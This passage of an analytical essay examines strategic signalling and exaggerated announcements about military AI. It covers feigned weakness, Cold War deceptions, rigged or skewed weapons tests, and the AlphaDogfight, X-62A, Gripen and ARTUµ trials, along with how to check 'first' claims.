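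Mahnken recognizes much of the difficulty. The strategy would require detailed knowledge of the rival's bureaucracy and channels that the rival finds credible, and he thinks the United States understands China and Russia less well than it understood the Soviet Union in the late Cold War. He also points out that many decisions to reveal or conceal follow from classification rules and habit. A puzzling announcement about an autonomous weapon may therefore have no strategy behind it.

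### Playing weak

Strong states sometimes hide their strength even when showing it might prevent a war. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to advance into North Korea. China threatened to intervene but made few visible preparations, and Washington concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November, the American command estimated that it faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had in fact moved more than 300,000 troops into the country, marching them through the mountains and hiding them by day. Their attack broke the American-led offensive. Slantchev (2010) asked in *Feigning Weakness* why China had not displayed this army to deter the advance.

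Slantchev argues that a strong state wants its rival to think it strong and concede more during bargaining, but this conflicts with its wish to seem weak so that the rival is unprepared if bargaining fails. In his model, the state makes a demand, which its rival can accept or reject. A rival that rejects the demand then decides whether to pay for extra military preparations before the war.

Suppose these preparations raise the rival's chance of winning by 5 percentage points against a weak opponent and 15 points against a strong one, and cost as much as 10 points are worth. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is strong, the rival should prepare when

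15*q* + 5(1 − *q*) > 10

which means when *q* is above 50%. Suppose also that the rival initially puts the chance of a strong opponent at two in three. If strong states always made large demands and weak ones always made modest demands, the demand would give the answer away. In the outcome that Slantchev derives, strong states in this example make the modest demand half the time. Of six states, four are strong and two are weak, so the modest demands come from two strong states and two weak ones. A rival that hears a modest demand puts the chance of strength at 50%, just low enough that it does not prepare.

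A strong state that makes the modest demand gives up the better terms it might have won, but it lowers its risk of war and, if war comes anyway, meets an unprepared enemy. The modest demand lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the state is strong only from 67% to 50%, so the absence of a show of strength is fairly weak evidence that a state is weak.

Slantchev finds, surprisingly, that a strong state plays weak less often the more its rival would gain from preparing. If preparations raised the rival's chances against a strong opponent by 25 percentage points instead of 15, the rival would prepare whenever *q* was above 25%. It would then be so hard to lull that a strong state would play weak only one time in six.

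Historians disagree about whether China wanted to avoid the war. If it did not want to avoid it, its secrecy needs no special explanation. The model also deals with demands made in a crisis, whereas most AI announcements come in peacetime. It probably applies best to systems whose value depends on surprise, such as a drone tactic that the enemy has never trained against. A company that needs orders has much less reason to appear weak.

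### Two Cold War deceptions

Bluffs are easier to judge once the truth is known. In July 1955, Soviet M-4 heavy bombers flew over Moscow for the annual Aviation Day display. By the usual account, a group of them passed the spectators, circled back out of sight and flew past again, so American observers counted many more bombers than there were. American intelligence then projected a Soviet fleet of several hundred within a few years. From 1956, photographs from U-2 spy planes helped show that the real fleet was far smaller.

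The observers trusted their own count of aircraft more than they would have trusted a Soviet statement. The count was therefore an index in Jervis's sense, but one that Moscow could manipulate. The display made the Soviet Union look stronger for a time, but Congress responded by voting extra money for American bombers, which could attack the Soviet Union. A bluff can thus provoke a large response that leaves the bluffer worse off. The US Air Force had little reason to question a high count that supported its own requests for aircraft.

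The second case involved a US Army interceptor meant to find an incoming warhead by its heat and destroy it by collision. The Army tested it four times in 1983 and 1984, in the Homing Overlay Experiment, and announced a hit on the fourth flight, in June 1984. In 1993 the New York Times, citing four former Reagan administration officials, reported that the Pentagon had rigged this flight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, the officials described a deception that targeted Moscow but also helped persuade Congress to spend more on missile defence. Aviation Week (1993) reported that Army officials denied rigging the test but acknowledged that others could have misinterpreted some of their actions. *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, nevertheless treated the rigging as fact.

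*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits in order to influence Soviet views of American missile defence. The plan was in place for the first two test flights but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. On the fourth flight the interceptor hit the target, guided by its own infrared sensor. The Pentagon had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and it did not tell Congress about this or about the deception plan. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, and it found that the Pentagon had not misrepresented the experiment's performance.

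The announcement that the interceptor had hit its target was true, but it left out an important test condition, so anyone who heard only the announcement could have overestimated the interceptor's chances against a real warhead. The abandoned plan would have been worse because it would have reduced the risk of public failure, and that risk is much of what makes a test convincing. The plan also shows how hard it is to deceive a foreign government without deceiving one's own legislature. If the interceptor had passed close enough on either of the first two flights, Congress and Moscow would both have seen the same false hit.

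Mahnken uses the experiment as a case study of disclosure for strategic advantage, but the evidence of an advantage is weak. The claim that the wider deception led the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars comes from unnamed officials, and the success the Army celebrated was real. The 1993 press reports were also partly wrong, so an exposé may be no more accurate than the original announcement.

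### Which audience pays the sender

A rival rewards an exaggeration only indirectly, by backing down or wasting money, whereas legislatures, customers and investors can pay the state or company directly. A useful question about any announcement is therefore who can reward the state or company for it, and for what. More than one audience may be able to do so. *U.S. Military Signals to China in the Asia-Pacific, 2015–2022* (Qi and Li, 2023) compared naval operations, bomber flights and media coverage, and concluded that the United States may have been trying both to deter China and to sustain support at home.

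Budgets create a strong incentive to overstate results because a bad test can end a programme. The Airborne Self-Protection Jammer was an electronic device meant to protect American aircraft from radar-guided weapons. In a speech that appears in FAS's *AN/ALQ-165 Airborne Self Protection Jammer (ASPJ)*, Senator David Pryor described a 1990 hearing at which the Pentagon inspector general's office said someone had manipulated the test reports to play down the jammer's flaws. Officials promised accurate reports in future, but according to Pryor, congressional investigators later found that the Navy had skewed them again. Pryor was a determined critic of the jammer, but he was citing official inquiries. The manipulation could mislead the people who decided on funding, even if no foreign government heard of it.

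Companies competing for a contract face a similar temptation. In June 1997, Boeing and its subcontractor TRW tested a missile-defence sensor that was supposed to tell warheads from decoys. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), they reported that the test had met its main objectives, while noting some sensor abnormalities. Fox News' *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed* gave a stronger account of the investigators' findings, reporting that the contractors, the Pentagon and a review team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all exaggerated the test's success. By then nearly five years had passed and the missile-defence programme had chosen a competing design. A Pentagon spokesman said the report "doesn't matter", since the programme no longer used the hardware. Corrections to the US Army's claims about its Patriot missiles in the 1991 Gulf War also came after the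 fighting had ended. A company or government that expects such delays has less reason to fear being caught exaggerating.

Companies that want to sell can also have reason to be discreet. Ernest Herold, who worked on defence investment at NATO and on sales to NATO at IBM, said on International Security's podcast that companies want to pursue whatever advances sales, but care more about keeping a good relationship with their clients. A firm that reveals a customer's secrets may lose the next contract, but it can still boast about what it is free to discuss. An air force that has bought the product may welcome the boast, because it makes the purchase look wise.

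Investors may react to a "first" within hours, but proving that a weapon works in ordinary units can take years. A publicly traded company, or one seeking new investors, therefore gains from announcing early. Securities law can punish false statements to investors, so the company has another reason to leave facts out rather than lie. Inside armed forces, a programme manager may want a visible success before moving to the next post.

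Announcements can also attract recruits. Boudreau and Roy (2025), in *Private Strength and Public Signals*, a paper still in progress, model two countries that dispute a territory, each unsure how strong the other is. A country can become stronger by recruiting soldiers, but people join an army partly because it is strong, so recruiting means disclosing some of that strength. The rival may then observe it, though imperfectly. The paper examines how much a country should disclose, and how the answer changes with the size of the territory, the country's initial strength and people's own wish to serve. A military that needs software engineers faces a similar problem, because it may have to advertise its most interesting AI work to hire them, and foreign intelligence services can read the advertisement.

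A government at war can gain more in morale and foreign aid by revealing secrets than it loses by giving them away. *Is Warfare Becoming More Performative?* (Spector, 2025) examines three operations from June 2025: Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, Israel's strikes on Iranian leaders and air defences, and the American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. All three governments quickly published unusual detail. Ukraine revealed that it had coordinated 117 drones across five time zones and had used commercial trucks to bring them close to their targets. Israel disclosed that it had placed autonomous systems inside Iran months earlier. The United States said it had sent B-2 bombers towards the Pacific as decoys while the strike force took another route.

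Each disclosure made it harder to use the same method again. Spector, a US Navy officer, thinks the gains probably justified this. Ukraine's drone technology changes every few months, so the methods it revealed would soon have been out of date. Ukraine was also trying to keep foreign aid flowing after a run of setbacks, and its success improved morale at home. Israel wanted to show its allies that its attacks were precise. Spector thinks the United States was addressing China at least as much as Iran.

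The effect on rivals is the least certain part of this argument, since Spector acknowledges that it is hard to know what leaders in Moscow and Beijing concluded. He also expects such disclosures to lose their effect with repetition. American drone strikes, for example, once held the world's attention but had become routine news by the 2010s. Governments that compete for attention in this way have a growing incentive to make each new operation or machine sound more remarkable than the last.

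## Dogfight trials from simulator to F-16

Dogfights against human pilots have produced some of the most striking headlines about military AI. These trials are easier to check than most demonstrations because the organisers, one of the competing teams and an Air Force test pilot have all published technical accounts of what information the software had and what it had to do.

### AlphaDogfight

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020 to find out whether software could learn one-on-one dogfighting before a larger programme tried it in real aircraft. Eight teams, the smallest a four-person firm, spent less than a year training AI agents to fly a simulated F-16. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and broadcast the three-day final live in August 2020. Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, won the final, where its agent beat Lockheed Martin's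 by 16 kills to 4. The agent then won all five rounds against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules as the Lockheed Martin team met them. The only weapon was a simplified gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. There were no bullets, so neither side had to aim ahead of a moving target. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

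(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500

which made an attack from 500 feet twice as destructive as one from 1,750. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted five minutes was a draw.

The simulator gave each agent the opponent's position, speed and orientation with no sensor errors, so the agents did not have to perceive what the adversary was doing. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that this is the hardest part of a dogfight (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*).

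Banger fought in a virtual-reality headset. APL intended its display to match the information the agent received, and added an enlarged outline of the enemy aircraft and gauges for distance and closing speed. But he had to read and interpret these while flying. Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, acknowledged that the arrangement put the pilot at a disadvantage. It did help him in one respect, because he made turns at nine times the force of gravity in the last round without feeling any of it.

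Both finalists used reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin's agent had three separately trained flying programs, one that tried to get behind the opponent and two that concentrated on shooting. A fourth program chose between them ten times a second. The team rewarded the flying programs for useful steps, such as pointing the nose at the opponent, because an untrained program would almost never score a hit by chance. The first opponents were easy scripted aircraft, and they became harder as the agent improved. Training a single flying program took up to a month. Heron's agent relied on reinforcement learning alone. It adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times. Bell said in a live question-and-answer session that this made its flying smoother and its aim steadier (Aviation Today, 2020).

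The Lockheed Martin team also found that the same agent could behave differently on different computer chips. The outputs differed by only about one part in a million, far less than a real jet differs from its simulated model, but the differences accumulated over thousands of control decisions and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

Heron's agent won mostly at the merge, the moment when two fighters flying towards each other pass. It flew straight at Banger and hit him with very accurate gunfire before he could draw it into a manoeuvring fight. Pilots at the event pointed out that such passes would break the safety rules of real training. A real enemy would not have to follow those rules, but a pilot whose life is at risk may still be less willing to chance a head-on collision than a program flying a simulated aircraft.

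Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0, again with many head-on shots. Two agents with quite different designs won all ten of their rounds against human pilots, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The results also suggest that the conditions strongly affected the score. Software that always has its opponent's exact position, and can keep its aircraft's nose within one degree of it, has a huge advantage when damage depends on where the nose points.

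The official accounts included these limits but gave them little prominence. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) said that the fights were simulated and that the agent went on to "dominate the main event". The programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said that the AI had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment". APL's own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), begins with the finding that AI agents "could surpass the performance of human experts" and mentions "unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information" only in the conclusion. The Sandboxx headline reported a "flawless victory" over a human fighter pilot and left out the simulator, although the article explained the headset and quoted Bell's caveat. These statements were all true of the simulation, but they exaggerated mainly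 by what they would lead a hurried reader to infer about real aircraft.

The live broadcast made the result hard to fake and would have kept DARPA from quietly dropping a defeat. But a defeat would have done the agency little harm. Javorsek had said that the trials were about increasing trust in AI "regardless of whether the human or machine wins". According to DeMay and colleagues, DARPA and APL worked to maximize publicity, modelled the commentary on a television sports show and wanted to attract companies from outside the defence industry. A close loss would have served that purpose nearly as well. The event is therefore good evidence of what happened in the simulator, but DARPA's willingness to hold it shows little about how confident the agency was.

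### From simulation to live flight

The larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 with computers that let software fly it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew the aircraft in 12 tests between 1 and 16 December 2022. ACE's agents practised dogfighting, while agents from a separate programme at the laboratory practised combat beyond visual range. The laboratory's commander called the tests a "historic first" for "advanced tactical AI capabilities on a live fighter jet".

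DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) stated plainly that the jet was real but the enemy aircraft and weapons were simulated. It also mentioned the safety pilot who was ready to take over. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed ACE, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results, without saying how large they were. The flights showed that software trained in a simulator could control a full-size fighter through combat manoeuvres, which AlphaDogfight could not have shown.

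In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 in trials that lasted a couple of weeks. The Air Force and DARPA announced the trials seven months later, on 17 April 2024. The Air Force's release, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), opened with the news that the team had been a finalist for a major aviation prize. The pilots began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other "at 1,200 miles per hour".

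The figure of 1,200 miles per hour was almost certainly the closing speed, the combined speed at which the two jets approached each other, although the release did not specify this. If each jet had flown that fast, both would have been well above the speed of sound, where fighters cannot turn tightly. In a similar flight the following May, the X-62A flew at a little over 550 miles per hour, and two jets flying head-on at that speed would close at about 1,100. A reader who took 1,200 as the speed of the AI's aircraft would have doubled it. The closing speed is still impressive, since the jets would cover the last 2,000 feet between them in just over a second.

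The release also reported 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to "flight-critical software". The flights appear to cover the whole effort since the first AI agents went into the aircraft, so not all 21 were dogfights. The number of changed lines measures how much work the engineers did. Because the software kept changing, sometimes within a day, a result from one flight may not apply to the version that flew in the next.

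The statement that no safety pilot had to switch off the AI during the dogfights was more informative. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights with one unchanging program, a record of no interventions would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a program that needed one on up to 13% of flights. That result is respectable for a research aircraft but far from the reliability an air force would want in a fleet.

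DARPA titled its announcement *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* put that claim in quotation marks and reported early on that a pilot was in the cockpit. The article also quoted Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, as saying that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

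Neither official announcement mentioned how the AI knew where its opponent was. A year later, Air Force test pilot Gregory Search wrote in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the agent received "all requisite data from the adversary" instead of working it out from sensors. The other aircraft in effect reported its own position, in a message of fewer than 100 numbers. The tests with real jets therefore kept the least realistic feature of AlphaDogfight. Search adds that the X-62A had not faced jamming or an uncooperative adversary.

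Safety rules may have had the opposite effect on the fight. Under AlphaDogfight's damage formula, a head-on pass that ended at 2,000 feet would have done about a sixth as much damage as one continued to 500 feet at the same speed. Officials did not publish how they scored the live fights, but if the X-62A had to stay at least 2,000 feet away, it could not have used Heron's winning tactic to full effect.

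### The missing score

At the April 2024 briefing, officials said the AI agents had "performed well in general" but declined to give the win–loss record, citing national security. DARPA's later programme page, *ACE*, also omits it. By the unravelling argument, a sender that can prove a good result should publish it, so silence would suggest a poor one. DARPA had also set a precedent by publicly broadcasting AlphaDogfight's 5–0 result.

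The agents may have done poorly, since they had trained in a simulator that differed from the real jet and the pilots in the other F-16 had long experience in the air. But the Associated Press reporter Tara Copp wrote in May 2024 that some AI versions under test on the X-62A were "already beating human pilots in air-to-air combat". She did not give a source for this or say how many versions were losing, and the wins may have included simulated fights. Even so, consistent defeats would be hard to reconcile with her report.

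Secrecy is also a plausible reason for withholding the F-16 dogfight scores. Scores from real aircraft, with real pilots and current tactics, would help a rival judge how quickly American combat drones were improving, while a simulator score reveals little about the Air Force. The military does publish some other results from the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that software meant to keep the X-62A within safe limits passed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The military may have released these perfect safety results and withheld the dogfight scores to hide failure, but it may also have been following a sensible rule about disclosing tactics.

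The officials explained that the test was not mainly about winning. Hefron said that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the testing. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that anyone who saw ACE as a program that could dogfight had missed the point, because dogfighting was a problem chosen to get AI into the air. This fits how the team worked, constantly changing the software and building up from defence to attack, so a total of wins and losses would have mixed different programs in different starting positions. However, there would have been no win–loss record to protect if none of the fights had a winner.

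The most likely explanation combines the last two. Individual fights probably had outcomes, but the total was not a good measure of the AI, and security rules gave officials a reason not to discuss it. The AI's record could still have been disappointing, and the same rules would have kept it from the public. By a rough calculation, the officials' silence should change an outsider's mind only a little. An outsider might start out thinking that the AI was equally likely to have won or lost most of the fights. If officials had a 30% chance of publishing a winning record and no chance of publishing a losing one, their silence lowers the chance that the AI won most of the fights from 50% to about 41%.

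If the AI won most of the dogfights, leaving out the results understated its performance. If it lost most of them, "world first" probably gave many readers too high an opinion of it. DARPA's 2026 release on the newer F-16 testbeds doesn't settle the question. It says only that the X-62A "proved" that an AI agent could "autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight", which would be true even if the agent lost.

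### The Air Force secretary's ride

The April 2024 release also announced that Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, would soon fly in the X-62A, and he did so on 2 May. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes an hour-long flight in which the AI-controlled jet and a crewed F-16 came within 1,000 feet of each other and Kendall felt five times the force of gravity, but it does not report a winner. The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that they reported nothing until the flight was over.

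Kendall took a personal risk by riding in the X-62A, but his willingness to do so was probably weak evidence that the AI was safe. The jet flies with a safety pilot who can disengage the AI, and Johns Hopkins APL reported that the team had been running tests since April to prepare. If a faulty program endangered the jet once in 20 flights and a sound one once in 2,000, and the safety pilot failed to recover one time in 100, Kendall's risk would have been 1 in 2,000 with the faulty program and 1 in 200,000 with the sound one. Both risks are small enough that an official with a great deal to gain might have accepted either.

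Kendall did have a lot to gain. The Air Force was planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, the first to operate by 2028, and he told Copp that smaller, cheaper AI-controlled jets were the way ahead. A crash or a cancelled flight would have embarrassed him in front of the invited journalists, particularly after the advance notice, but they could not have seen a safety pilot briefly take over.

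Kendall's ride is fair evidence that the people who knew the software best expected it to fly a well-prepared set of manoeuvres without hitting the other jet or the ground. It is much weaker evidence that the software could beat a good pilot, because Kendall would have been just as safe in an aircraft that lost every round.

After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war, though he added that there would always be human oversight. The flight did not test whether the software could tell an enemy from an airliner. Kendall had taken a modest personal risk on the AI's flying but none on its decisions about weapons, where an error would endanger people in some future war. The drama of the ride probably made his remark more persuasive than it deserved to be.

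### The Gripen E and the trials of 2026

In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing attempted a harder kind of fight, combat beyond visual range. Under a Swedish government contract, they put Helsing's AI agent, Centaur, into a Gripen E fighter. On 11 June 2025, days before the Paris Air Show, Helsing (2025) announced that Centaur had flown the jet over the Baltic Sea, handled complex manoeuvres and given the pilot commands to fire. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

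These flights were more realistic than the X-62A's dogfights in one important way, because Centaur used data from the Gripen's own sensors. Saab (2025) reported three flights. To test the agent, the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the data that the jet normally receives from commanders. Saab did not publish how well the agent performed. The human pilot remained responsible for firing, and Saab wrote that the agent "cued" him to do so.

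Helsing mentioned a second, human-controlled Gripen as the opponent, and readers could easily conclude that it took part in every flight. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reported that the first two flights relied on a simulator and that only the third was against a crewed Gripen D. An official told Janes that a Gripen E had taken off with the agent aboard on 28 May, so the simulator most likely supplied only the opponent. The headline's "world-first" also needs some qualification, since American agents had flown against simulated opponents beyond visual range in December 2022.

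Helsing's head of AI, Antoine Bordes, claimed that Centaur already offered "human-level capabilities to control aircraft during high complexity missions" and that its training created "mission-ready" systems, "as proven by its integration" on the Gripen. That integration, which took less than six months, proves that the software can run on a modern fighter and steer it. A claim of human-level ability needs a comparison with humans, and neither company published a score. Bordes's claim, made on behalf of a company with a product to sell, goes further beyond its published evidence than any other official statement about these trials.

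Saab has since developed its own agents. In November 2026 it announced that the agents had flown the Gripen E in scenarios beyond visual range, and Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* described the capability as "validated under real flight conditions". The announcement did not include the number of flights, the opponent or the results, so "validated" could mean anything from a smooth flight to a series of victories.

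The most informative American trial of 2026 was HAVE HEAT. Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62A carried an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38, a small training jet, and passed its data to an AI agent. In eight flights in April, the agent completed 27 intercepts. Lockheed Martin, which makes the sensor, said that earlier tests had relied more heavily on simulated target information. The trial begins to fill the gap that Search had identified. However, an intercept, which requires the agent to fly to a good position against a target, is not a dogfight. The Air Force also did not say how many attempts the agent made or how hard the T-38 tried to get away.

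According to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a report in a Greek aviation magazine, Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI, flew two uncrewed FQ-44A jets through coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over Nevada on 26 October 2026. The jets have no cockpit, so nobody aboard could have taken over. The test is therefore a stronger sign of confidence in the software than a flight with a safety pilot, although a crash would have destroyed only an aircraft.

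### What the trials establish about air combat

The trials became more realistic over six years, but their published results did not become more informative.

| Trial | Opponent | How the AI located it | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Pilot in a virtual-reality headset | Exact data from the simulator | AI won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated data | No score |
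| X-62A, September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Data from the opponent | No score, but no safety pilot had to intervene |
| Gripen E, May and June 2025 | Simulated aircraft, then a crewed Gripen D | The jet's own sensors, at least against the Gripen D | No score |
| X-62A, April 2026 | T-38 training jet | Infrared sensor | 27 intercepts, number of attempts unknown |

The only published score against a human pilot, 5–0, comes from the simulator, the least realistic trial. There is no public figure for how often AI beats pilots in real jets, and forecasters should not use the simulator score in its place. The lack of published scores from later trials does not prove that the results were bad, since security rules tighten as tests approach real combat.

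Software can nevertheless outfly an expert in a gun-only duel when it knows exactly where the opponent is. It can also control a real fighter close to another aircraft at high speed and steer towards a live target with a real sensor. It was therefore wrong to dismiss AlphaDogfight as a video game that would never leave the simulator. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI-enabled systems "routinely" flew mock dogfights within visual range.

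There is much less public evidence on the problems that decide modern air combat. *Search* lists some of the problems real sensors have in a fight: warning receivers report threats that are not there, radars give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras lose a target against the sky. An enemy will try to make these problems worse. The trials have not publicly shown how well an agent copes with jamming and decoys, tells friend from foe, or fights as part of a large group against another group that is trying to win, or how often it would fire at the wrong aircraft.

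The Air Force could run a more convincing trial without revealing any tactics. It could freeze one version of the software, announce the number of fights in advance, make the agent rely on its own sensors, and let the opposing pilots jam and deceive it. Even if the score stayed secret, an independent body such as GAO could tell Congress whether the trial met those conditions and whether the AI won more often than it lost.

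## Claims to be first, from the AI copilot to the autonomous kill

Officials and companies presented several of the live air-combat trials as firsts without publishing a score. A claim to be first requires only one success in a category that nothing earlier fits, and whoever makes the claim chooses the category.

The sender of an announcement can nearly always find a category in which its test is the first. Suppose five earlier tests resemble the new one, but each lacked at least one of its features, such as a jet engine or a radar-guided missile. Naming one missing feature for each earlier test produces a description that only the new test fits. This takes at most five qualifiers, and often fewer, because one qualifier can exclude several earlier tests. Readers therefore learn little from the word "first" alone. A claim is more informative if it needs few qualifiers and they describe something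 difficult.

### The qualifier test

A reader can check a claim by writing it out with every qualifier, including any that the headline omits, then removing each qualifier in turn, restoring it before removing the next, and looking for an earlier event that fits the wider description. If removing a qualifier makes the claim false, that qualifier marks part of what was new. If the claim stays true after each removal, the reader can try removing qualifiers in pairs, because two of them may exclude the same precedent. The last step is to check the versions in headlines and press reports, which have often lost a qualifier or two.

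The test can only reveal public precedents. It also assumes that the event happened as described, which is sometimes the weakest part of the claim.

### The AI copilot

On 15 December 2020, a U-2 spy plane flew from Beale Air Force Base in California with ARTUµ, a program named after the Star Wars droid R2-D2. The U.S. Air Force's release, *AI Copilot*, announced the "first military flight with artificial intelligence" and called the program "a working aircrew member". Will Roper, the Air Force's head of acquisition, went further in Popular Mechanics, where he called ARTUµ "the mission commander, the final decision authority on the human-machine team", according to The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*.

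The exercise simulated a missile strike. ARTUµ searched for enemy launchers, while the pilot, a major with the call sign "Vudu", flew the aircraft and watched for hostile planes. Both tasks needed the U-2's radar. ARTUµ decided how to divide the radar between them, and the pilot could not overrule it. According to Roper's account in The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020), the aircraft gave ARTUµ complete control of the radar and "switched off" the program's access to other subsystems. The War Zone could not tell which radar he meant, because the U-2 does not usually carry one designed to search for aircraft. The choice between the two tasks may therefore have been partly simulated too.

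The Air Force also credited ARTUµ with "tactical navigation" but did not explain what that involved. Engadget wrote that the program determined where the pilot should fly, which is hard to confirm from the official account. Vudu told the Washington Post that the AI's role was "very narrow", that it did its tasks well and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command".

*Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* (Kahn, 2020) explains that the Air Force created ARTUµ by adapting MuZero, a published algorithm from Google's DeepMind that had mastered chess and Go. The program gained points for finding targets and lost points if the simulated U-2 was shot down. It trained on more than half a million simulated runs. On the real flight, it faced another computer program in what the Air Force called a "precisely constructed scenario". DeepMind had no part in the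 project and learned of it from the press.

ARTUµ could not land the aircraft if the pilot fell ill, as a human copilot can, or call off the mission, as a human mission commander can. Roper's title fits only its authority over the radar, and the team gave it that authority partly for effect. An Air Force spokesman told the Post that the team had left out a manual override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment". The missing override is therefore weak evidence of how far the Air Force trusted the software, especially since a bad radar decision in a simulated strike would have harmed nobody.

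The most defensible claim is that this was the first publicly known flight on which a machine-learning program had final control over a sensor on a military aircraft. Broader claims have precedents, one of them from the same laboratory. The U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Federal Lab achieves flight with Kubernetes* reports that a U-2 had already run "advanced machine learning algorithms" in flight on 22 September 2020. In October 1998, Boeing (1998) announced the first flight of an Apache helicopter with a "pilot's associate", which responded to spoken commands and gave advice "based on artificial intelligence technology". The US Army paid for it, and Boeing promoted it with references to Star Wars and talking "sidekicks". NASA and Boeing also flew a neural network on an F-15 in tests that ended in April 1999. *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* (Davidson, Bosworth and colleagues,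 2003) reports that the network estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls and passed the estimates to the flight controller in real time.

| Version of the claim | Earlier case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| First machine-learning program with the final say over a sensor on a military aircraft | None known | Holds |
| First machine-learning program to run on a military aircraft in flight | U-2, September 2020 | False |
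| First AI to assist the crew of a military aircraft | Apache prototype, October 1998 | False |
| First AI to help control an aircraft | NASA's F-15, April 1999 | False |

*User acceptance of an intelligent user interface*, a paper on the Apache's software, describes "explicit models of crew tasks" that the software's designers built, whereas ARTUµ learned from practice. A defender of the Air Force could therefore call them different kinds of AI, but that argument does not help with the U-2 flight in September. The release's headline is false on any ordinary reading, and so is the U.S. Air Force's photo caption, according to which AI "took flight aboard a military aircraft for the first time". Inside Defense wrote that AI had never before controlled "any part of an aircraft" in US military history. The F-15 tests do not contradict that claim, but only because NASA ran them.

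The grand titles also created a problem for the Air Force. The day before the flight, Roper had said that AI in the cockpit would have a "confounding effect on adversaries", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U-2 Flies with Artificial Intelligence as Its Co-Pilot*, but the announcement also confused some people at home. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, told Kahn that it was only a small step from this test to software that directs lethal force. Roper had in fact written that the Air Force was not ready for fully autonomous aircraft because an adversary could trick current AI too easily, but readers who knew only that an AI had commanded a mission would not have guessed this.

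### The Kızılelma's missile shot

In *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), Baykar claimed that its Kızılelma drone was the first unmanned fighter to destroy a jet-powered target with a beyond-visual-range missile. The company also made the much broader claim that the Kızılelma was "the first and only platform in the world" to have shown that it could fight other aircraft.

Baykar's wide claim is false. In December 2002, an American Predator drone fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi MiG-25, and the MiG then shot down the drone, according to Guinness World Records' *First aerial battle involving an unmanned aerial vehicle*. In November 2017, a larger American drone, the Reaper, destroyed a small target drone with a heat-seeking missile. European Security & Defence (2025) cited the Reaper when it called the wide claim "not strictly true", but accepted a narrower one about beyond-visual-range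 missiles.

The narrow claim would still hold without the word "fighter", because no earlier drone is publicly known to have used a beyond-visual-range air-to-air missile successfully. It would also hold if only "beyond-visual-range" were dropped, because the Reaper is a propeller-driven drone that few people would call a fighter. Without both qualifiers, it becomes the claim that no drone had ever destroyed a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile, which is very probably false. In September 2020 a Reaper "successfully employed" a Sidewinder missile against a BQM-167, a jet-powered target drone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper AIM-9X test* (2020). The broadcaster TRT World (2025) dropped both qualifiers in its headline and replaced "destroyed" with "fire", but the Predator had fired an air-to-air missile at a jet, a MiG-25, 23 years earlier.

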